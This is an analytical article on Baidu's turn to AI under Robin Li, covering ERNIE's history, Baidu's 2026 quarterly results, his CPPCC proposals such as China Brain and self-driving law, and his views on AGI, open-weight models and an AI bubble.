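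OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. On 16 March 2023 Li presented Ernie Bot, the first such chatbot from a large Chinese internet company, and admitted it was not perfect. He showed recordings instead of a live demonstration. Baidu's Hong Kong shares fell by as much as 10% and closed about 6% down, then more than recovered the next day as early testers gave better reviews. Baidu opened Ernie Bot to the public at the end of August, when it got official approval.

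The newest model, ERNIE 5.5 Flash Preview, came out in November 2026. It has 280 billion parameters, the numbers a model learns in training, but uses only 14 billion of them for each word or piece of a word, which lowers the cost of running it. Baidu says it ranks second among the world's open-weight models on Code Arena WebDev, a ranking for building websites. That is a good result, but it covers only one kind of task, and Baidu chose the ranking. Investors were less impressed. Reuters, as cited in 凤凰网财经's *百度三季度收入持平利润大降* (2026), reported fears that Baidu had fallen behind Alibaba, DeepSeek and Moonshot AI, and a much cooler reception than for earlier ERNIE models.

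Baidu also trails in AI app usage. ByteDance's chatbot Doubao led the ranking of AI apps in China in September 2026 with 419 million monthly users, while Baidu's entry, an office assistant, came tenth, according to 快马财媒's *AI收入首超53%股价却创出新低，百度还在替算力打工* (2026). The ranking is a little unfair to Baidu because it omits the company's main app, which also answers questions with AI. But that app lost 104 million monthly users in a year, falling to 604 million in September (中国商报's *百度核心AI新业务收入占比连续3个季度过半* (2026)).

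At Baidu's conference on 12 November 2026, Li said that in the early days of large models, Baidu's engineers liked to fine-tune open models, training them further on examples from their own line of business (刘, 2026, *李彦宏：AI变革时代百度踩过这些坑*). The results were good at first, but the fine-tuned models quickly fell behind whenever a better general model appeared. Li therefore forbade business departments to train models and gave the work to one specialist department. Every department then wanted an agent, a program that carries out tasks by itself, so Baidu spread its people too thin and fewer projects succeeded. Li now holds monthly meetings to cut the list of projects.

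This account is candid and plausible, but it mainly describes wasted effort and does not explain why the specialist department's own models failed to stay ahead. The trade journalist 王 (2026), in *李彦宏坐镇，年轻人冲锋，老将离场*, puts more weight on sales. He argues that Wang Haifeng, the technology chief whose team built Ernie Bot, was strong on research but weaker at turning it into revenue, and that Li has since taken direct charge of the models. In July 2026 Baidu made Sun Tianxiang, a 29-year-old new hire, head of its base-model department. Li promised in November to keep developing frontier models alongside models for particular applications, as 可 (2026) reports in *百度发布两款文心应用模型*.

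### What the spending has earned

Baidu (2026) published its third-quarter results on 16 November. The figures below, reported by 凤凰网财经 and 快马财媒, exclude the video site iQiyi.

| RMB billion | Q3 2025 | Q3 2026 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Online marketing | 15.3 | 11.9 | −22% |
| including AI-based marketing | 2.8 | 2.4 | −15% |
| AI cloud infrastructure | 4.2 | 8.2 | +94% |
| AI applications | 2.6 | 2.6 | flat |
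| All revenue | 24.7 | 25.0 | +1% |
| Operating profit, before share-based pay and similar items | 2.2 | 1.7 | −24% |
| Capital spending | 3.4 | 7.3 | more than doubled |

Baidu classes 53% of this revenue as AI business, but the cloud supplied all of the growth. AI-based marketing had grown by 262% in the year to the third quarter of 2025, and Baidu had called it a second source of growth. Baidu attributes the lack of growth outside the cloud to the economy, competition and its own choice to put users of AI search before short-term income. AI search conflicts with advertising income because advertisers pay by the click, and people have less reason to click on advertisements when the search engine answers their question itself.

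Cloud revenue is also less profitable than the advertising revenue it replaces. Gross profit, which is revenue minus the direct costs of earning it, fell from about RMB11.7 billion to RMB9.9 billion. 快马财媒 puts the usual gross margin on search advertising at 70% or more. If the RMB3.4 billion of lost advertising had a 70% margin, losing it cut gross profit by RMB2.4 billion. The RMB3.7 billion of new revenue made up only about RMB0.6 billion of that, which implies a margin of roughly 15%. This crude estimate probably understates the cloud's margin, because the cost of attracting visitors to Baidu's sites also rose.

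Baidu is borrowing to fund its capital spending, which exceeded its operating cash flow by RMB4.7 billion in the quarter. Its bank loans doubled in nine months to about RMB51 billion, but it has RMB276.6 billion in cash and investments, so it can afford this for some time. Its research spending fell from a peak of RMB24.9 billion in 2021 to RMB22.1 billion in 2024. It was RMB5.2 billion in the third quarter of 2025 and 7% lower a year later, at about RMB4.8 billion.

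Investors value Baidu's AI businesses far less than its management does. On 17 November 2026 Baidu's Hong Kong shares closed at their lowest price in five years, which valued the company at HK$194 billion, or about US$25 billion. That is well below the value of its cash and investments, and half of the US$50 billion that Baidu hopes to get for its chip business, Kunlun, when it lists it, according to 数智研究社.

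### Early, or early and overtaken?

The case for Li is that he invested in AI early and that his projects have lasted. He backed deep learning in 2013, when it was still unproven, and had Baidu design chips before export controls made Chinese ones valuable. He kept paying for driverless cars for years without a return, and they now carry passengers in China and the Gulf. Baidu's advertising revenue would very likely have declined anyway as people moved to other companies' apps, and without AI the company would have had nothing to replace it.

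Li's critics start from the same dates and argue that a company with a ten-year lead in research, hundreds of millions of users and the first big Chinese chatbot should not have ended up tenth in a ranking of AI apps. 王 repeats a saying that people apply to ERNIE, about getting up early and still arriving late at the market, and notes that Baidu has spent over RMB100 billion on research in a decade. Baidu's market value peaked at more than US$120 billion in 2021. At a business summit in Shenzhen the day after the results, Li said that the final value of AI lies in applications (东方财富网's *百度集团董事长李彦宏：AI的最终价值在应用层* (2026)). Baidu is doing poorly by that standard, since its revenue from AI applications did not grow.

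The critics are right about language models and consumer apps, where Baidu lost its lead. Li's case is stronger in chips and cloud, though so far only in revenue. He and Yang Yuanqing, the head of Lenovo, agreed in November that it was too early to judge AI by its returns, according to 第一财经's *李彦宏再谈AI转型的坑* (2026). That argument is fair for a data centre built last year but less fair for Baidu's AI programme, which began in 2013.

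These figures don't separate Li's contribution from those of Ng, Lu, Wang and several thousand engineers. Because he has voting control, the turn could not have happened against his will, so he bears responsibility for it, but that doesn't show that he conceived it. It is also unclear from the accounts what another chief executive would have done with the same search profits. Li says he decided to open a public search site in 2001 despite opposition from managers and investors, but there is no similar account of him forcing through the turn to AI against advice. In his account of the fine-tuned models, he was correcting a mistake that Baidu had made under his leadership.

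## Li's policy proposals and public statements on AI

Li sat for ten years on the Chinese People's Political Consultative Conference (CPPCC), which meets every March alongside the legislature. This gave him a formal way to advise the government about AI while Baidu was building its AI business. Many of his proposals there would have helped Baidu, though some would have helped its competitors too.

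### What a CPPCC member can do

Members of the Chinese People's Political Consultative Conference (CPPCC) advise the government, the legislature and the courts, and submit proposals on major political and social questions, according to China Daily's *Roles and functions of Chinese People's Political Consultative Conference* (2020). They cannot pass laws or give orders to ministries, because the CPPCC has no legislative or administrative power (Yeh, *Beijing reshuffles advisory body ahead of Two Sessions conclave in March*, 2023).

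CGTN (2025) reports that every proposal from a CPPCC member must receive a reply, whether or not the government adopts it. Members submitted 6,019 proposals in the year after the 2024 session. The CPPCC formally filed 5,091 of them, or 85%, and 99.9% of those were "handled". That figure includes every filed proposal that was dealt with, whether or not it changed a policy.

Willy Lam, a scholar of Chinese politics, told the Taipei Times in 2013 that the body was "a talking shop" and a way for the Communist Party to hand out rewards. He said members gained status and contacts, but were also given a hint not to embarrass the party. Baidu depended on government licences, so the contacts were probably useful to Li even when nobody acted on his proposals.

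Li served two terms on the CPPCC National Committee, from 2013 to 2023, though short biographies often give only the dates of his first term, 2013 to 2018. The state news agency included him in the member list for the 12th committee, published in February 2013. The list for the 13th came out in January 2018 with 2,158 names, according to DBW.cn's *Member list of 13th CPPCC National Committee released* (2018), and articles from 2019 and 2021 on the CPPCC's English website identify Li as a member of that committee. He was not on the list for the 14th in January 2023.

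Other internet bosses left the advisory body and the legislature at the same time. Bloomberg noted that chip researchers and engineers replaced them, and saw this as a sign that Beijing still distrusted private enterprise and was focusing on its technology race with the United States.

### China Brain

In a speech at the Great Hall of the People in Beijing in March 2015, Li proposed that the state set up and fund a national AI programme called China Brain (环球网, *李彦宏吁设“中国大脑”计划*, 2015). His models were the Manhattan Project, the Apollo programme and the Human Genome Project, which he credited with giving American industry its lead. He said that China was not far behind in AI and could overtake through a national effort. He pointed out that the European Union was already putting about €1.19 billion into a project to simulate the brain.

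Li asked for:

- dedicated state money for work on speech and image recognition, self-driving, medical diagnosis, forecasting, drones and robots
- a shared platform of several hundred thousand servers, where participants could get data, adjust models and build applications
- open competition between research teams, in place of officials choosing the winners beforehand
- market arrangements for passing the results to industry, services and the armed forces

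In remarks published by China's State Council (2015), Li described the China Brain platform as a public facility on which everybody could create something. He also wanted the military to take part. *'China brain' project seeks military funding as Baidu makes artificial intelligence plans* (Perez) reports that he gave two reasons, that the armed forces had plenty of money and that they had a great demand for new technology.

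The plan suited Baidu. The company already had a deep learning institute and Andrew Ng's laboratory, and few Chinese companies were better placed to run such a platform. State money would also have paid for research that Baidu was funding itself. But the proposal was more than a request for a subsidy. A platform open to everybody would have helped smaller competitors even more, since they could not afford servers on that scale.

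In August 2016 the National Development and Reform Commission, China's planning agency, invited applications for national AI laboratories. Early in 2017 it chose Baidu to lead a deep learning laboratory, one of 19 national laboratories approved in that round. At the opening on 2 March, Li said he was "very content" with what had become of his China Brain proposal, according to Synced's *China’s National Engineering Laboratory of Deep Learning Technology was Established* (2017). Qi Lu, then Baidu's president, also linked the laboratory to China Brain in a note reprinted in Synced's *Baidu leads China’s Construction of the Upcoming National Engineering Laboratory* (2017).

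The laboratory was much more modest than China Brain. Meng reported in the South China Morning Post that it was a research network that existed mostly online and had no physical site. Li had wanted the state to pay for the servers, but Baidu promised to contribute its own computing power, algorithms and data.

The national plan of July 2017, available in English in DigiChina's *Full Translation*, came closer to the scale Li had in mind, with the goal of making China the world's leading centre of AI innovation by 2030. Bloomberg later wrote that Li had championed policies that Beijing went on to adopt, although it wrongly placed him in the legislature. His proposals did come first, but that does not prove they influenced the policies. Liu Qingfeng, head of the speech technology company iFlytek, was also calling for a national AI strategy by 2016, and in March of that year Google DeepMind's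 program AlphaGo drew wide attention in China by beating the Go champion Lee Sedol. The official reply to Li's proposal would be better evidence, since it should show who considered the idea and what they agreed to do.

### Self-driving law and other requests

With his 2019 proposals, Li raised AI at the CPPCC for the fifth year running, according to Xinmin Evening News (2019). Most of his requests matched something Baidu sold or was developing.

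| Year | What Li proposed | Baidu's interest |
|---|---|---|
| 2015 | Let companies offer online booking of hospital appointments | A booking service of its own |
| 2017 | Use face recognition to find missing children; adaptive traffic lights | Face recognition and traffic technology |
| 2019 | Smart traffic lights and parking in pilot cities; better electronic medical records for AI research | Traffic systems and medical AI |
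| 2021 | Faster commercial use of self-driving cars; smart speakers for old people at home; data flow between internet platforms | Robotaxis, smart speakers and a search engine that could not see into rivals' apps |
| 2022 | Cars without a safety supervisor; quicker revision of the traffic law; greener data centres | Robotaxis and data centres |

*Robin Li's proposal focuses on healthcare and technology* (Meng, 2015) describes Li's hospital proposal, which addressed a real problem. Local governments ran booking sites that were hard to use, and many cities kept companies out. *Harness AI to help tackle tough issues, says Baidu's Li* (He, 2017) reports that Li also wanted a national database for comparing a found child's face with those of children reported missing. This proposal is harder to explain by profit, because Baidu could have supplied the software but the market was not large.

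Li's proposals match Baidu's business most closely on self-driving. In 2021 he asked for a national mechanism to promote commercial self-driving services, according to China Daily's *Baidu's Li makes a case for using emerging tech to sustain innovation* (2021). China Daily's *Suggestions and proposals from tech entrepreneurs* (2022) reports more specific proposals a year later. He wanted the central government to help local authorities allow cars with no safety supervisor, and to speed up the revision of the road traffic safety law.

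That law was written for cars with a human driver, who holds a licence and answers for offences. A company therefore needed special permission from each city to run cars without staff inside, and until then had to pay someone to sit in every car. A robotaxi with a paid supervisor saves no labour, so Baidu stood to gain a great deal from the change.

Baidu got its first permits for paid driverless rides five months after the proposal. But the police ministry had already published, in March 2021, a draft revision covering self-driving cars, and cities had their own reasons to attract the industry.

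Li continued to comment publicly on AI policy after losing his seat. In a March 2025 article for the website of the *People's Daily*, which ijiwei reprinted, he welcomed the government's support for large models. The accompanying summary says driverless cars needed to move beyond regional trials.

### Ethics and loss of control

Li made his best-known remark on AI ethics in March 2018, when he told the China Development Forum in Beijing that Chinese people were less sensitive about privacy and often willing to trade it for convenience. Many Chinese internet users objected angrily.

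Two months later, at a big-data fair in Guiyang, he offered four principles for AI. The highest was that AI must be safe and controllable. It should also give people more equal access to technology, help them learn and grow instead of replacing them, and bring them more freedom. Only the first principle concerns danger, and his example was a driverless car that hackers turn into a weapon. He did not say how a company should test for safety or when it should hold a product back.

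At the CPPCC in March 2019, Li called for government-led research on AI ethics and warned that misuse of personal data could violate people's privacy, as China Daily (2019) reports. This was a more careful position than he had taken a year before. He also called for more international exchange and wanted leading companies to take more responsibility for applying ethical principles. Baidu joined the Partnership on AI, an American-led group that works on such principles, in October 2018 but left in 2020.

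He was much less worried about AI escaping human control. That same March, he said people need not fear that AI will surpass and dominate them, because it had not reached that stage and never would. China Daily's *Tech suggestions and proposals from the 2019 two sessions* (2019) gives no argument for his claim that it never would.

There is little public record of Li's views on this question. The summary of his 2025 article mentions ethics and job losses, and says that AI should assist human development. Baidu and 16 other Chinese companies signed voluntary safety commitments in December 2024, but that is weak evidence of what Li himself believes. Ya-Qin Zhang, a former president of Baidu, went much further in 2023, when he signed a public statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority.

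### How far away is AGI?

At the VivaTech fair in Paris in May 2024, Li said that artificial general intelligence (AGI) was more than ten years away. He defined it as AI that is as smart as a human, or sometimes smarter. He argued that the best models were far from that level and that nobody knew how to reach it. Others in the industry were talking about two to five years. Li said he feared that AI was improving too slowly.

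Li's estimate that AGI would not arrive before 2034 could still prove right, but it looks less likely than it did. In late 2026, AI agents often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more, and AI has solved famous open problems in mathematics. By Li's definition, AI is now sometimes smarter than people. This doesn't mean that one system can match people at everything, and Li did not say which abilities would count. The second half of his argument has held up less well, because AI has kept improving quickly without prior agreement on a recipe for AGI.

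Reports of Li's speeches in November 2026 give no new date. The 2024 estimate was arguably a revision, since five years earlier he had said AI would never surpass people.

Li has been more optimistic about technology that Baidu sells. According to *Baidu's Robin Li on Artificial Intelligence* (Wang and Yu, 2023), he predicted that smart transport would make limits on buying and driving cars unnecessary in China by 2027 and largely end traffic jams by 2032. 2027 is only weeks away, and there are still far too few robotaxis to make those limits unnecessary.

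### From closed models to open weights

In 2024 Li repeatedly argued that businesses should choose closed models, which customers can use only through the owner's service, over open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download. In April he told Baidu's developers that open models would fall further and further behind. In July he called using them a tax on people who had not thought it through.

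Li argued that closed models performed better than open ones and earned their owners money to spend on computing power and researchers. He said a company with a strong large model could also use it to train small, cheap ones that beat open models of the same size. He rejected the comparison with open-source software, where thousands of programmers can find and fix mistakes. Someone who downloads a model gets a mass of numbers, he said, and does not know what mixture of data produced them, so a community cannot improve it in the same way.

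Li made a more original argument about computing power in an internal talk that leaked in September. Many customers share the machines that run a closed model, and Baidu kept its own more than 90% busy. A company that installs an open model for itself may leave its machines idle most of the time. If a server costs 100 yuan an hour and can answer 1,000 questions in that time, each answer costs 0.11 yuan at 90% use. At 10% use, each costs 1 yuan, even though the model itself is free.

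Developers of open models disagreed. Wang Xiaochuan, whose company Baichuan had released several, thought that most businesses would need open models because they were easier to adapt, and that closed ones would serve the rest. In July 2024 Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, wrote that developers could run Meta's largest open model on their own machines for about half the price of a closed model such as OpenAI's GPT-4o. That assumes they keep the machines reasonably busy, which Li doubted.

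But Li's point applies to private installations, and a cloud company can share one copy of an open model among thousands of customers as easily as it can a closed model. Baidu began doing this on its cloud with models from the Chinese laboratory DeepSeek in February 2025.

In January DeepSeek released R1, an open-weight model that roughly matched OpenAI's o1 on difficult mathematics and programming tests and cost far less to use. This badly weakened Li's claim that open models would keep falling behind. In mid-February Baidu said it would make its chatbot free, release the weights of its coming ERNIE 4.5 models and add DeepSeek to its search engine. On 30 June it published ten ERNIE 4.5 models, the largest with 424 billion parameters, under a licence that allows commercial use.

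Li explained the change to investors in February. He said Baidu had learned from DeepSeek that opening the best models helps them spread, because people are curious and try them. This reason was new and did not address his earlier objections. He still did not accept that outsiders would improve ERNIE or that private installations were efficient. In April he was still criticising DeepSeek's model as slow, expensive and limited to text.

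The market changed more than Li's reasoning did. When he believed Baidu had one of the best models in China, keeping it closed protected something customers would pay for. Once a strong competitor was free to download, a closed ERNIE risked having few users. Baidu kept its next flagship, ERNIE 5.0, closed when it launched that November, which fits this reading. Still, Li acted on the new evidence within a month, even though it hurt his pride.

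### Reorganise, or face a bubble

Li's main argument in November 2026 was that companies will gain little from AI until they change how they work. At the Baidu World conference in Beijing on 12 November, he called the result an "intelligent organization" and gave three principles for building one, which TechNode's *Baidu’s Robin Li says AI’s next phase is the “intelligent organization”* (2026) reports:

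1. Organise work around tasks that cut across job descriptions.
2. Write down what employees know, so that colleagues and AI agents can use it again.
3. Measure the results of each workflow and improve it.

Li expected jobs to fall into two broad groups: "builders", who would create products and services, and "sellers", who would do work that depends on communication and trust. The reasoning behind the principles is fairly sensible. If an agent can write a report in a minute but three departments then take a week to approve it, the company is hardly faster.

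Li used Baidu as his example. In a year, the number of agents active there each day rose from about 5,000 to 37,000, and the tasks they completed each week rose from 84,000 to more than a million. That works out to an increase from about 17 to about 27 tasks a week per agent. The figures do not measure the tasks' value or how many needed correcting, and Baidu's operating profit was falling at the time. Li himself had proposed in May counting daily active agents instead of tokens, the pieces of text by which suppliers measure and price AI use.

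财新网's *百度李彦宏：企业应围绕AI重新设计组织形态* (2026) attributes the speech's emphasis on how AI would transform companies to Baidu's effort to win users for its agents. Li's theory is also convenient for a seller of AI, because if a customer buys agents and earns nothing from them, the fault may lie with the customer's organisation instead of the product.

Five days later, at the APEC CEO Summit in Shenzhen, Li said that most companies had yet to see significant gains in revenue or profit from AI. Unless that changed, he said, "the concern that AI might be a bubble could well become a reality", quoted in AsiaOne's *Baidu CEO says AI investment must deliver profits to avoid bubble* (2026). Applications had spread more slowly than expected despite heavy infrastructure spending and rising token use, according to TechNode's *Baidu’s Robin Li warns of AI bubble risk* (2026).

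Li divided the industry into chips, cloud infrastructure, models and applications. Money spent on applications pays for the other three layers. If the companies using AI don't earn more from it, they will eventually cut back, and the chips and data centres bought to serve them will sit idle. Li again proposed reorganisation as the remedy. Yicai Global's *Unitree, Baidu Founders Split AI Outlooks Between Excitement for Breakthroughs and Urgency* (2026) reports that he wanted employees to take on several roles and companies to turn their experience into reusable digital knowledge.

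Li had sounded more relaxed about a bubble in October 2024, when he told a *Harvard Business Review* conference that one was inevitable, as in the dot-com years, and that perhaps 1% of AI companies would emerge as large and valuable businesses. By November 2026 Baidu had far more to lose, because its growth came from renting out computing power and it was borrowing to buy more.

Li's warning about AI spending is more credible than his advice to reorganise. He runs a company that sells AI infrastructure, so he has little to gain from telling a room of executives that their spending has not paid off, and he sees many customers' projects. However, press reports of the speech cite no survey or figures to support his claim about "most companies". His advice would steer companies towards products that Baidu sells, so it needs independent evidence that companies earned more after following his three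 principles than similar companies that bought the same agents but did not follow them.
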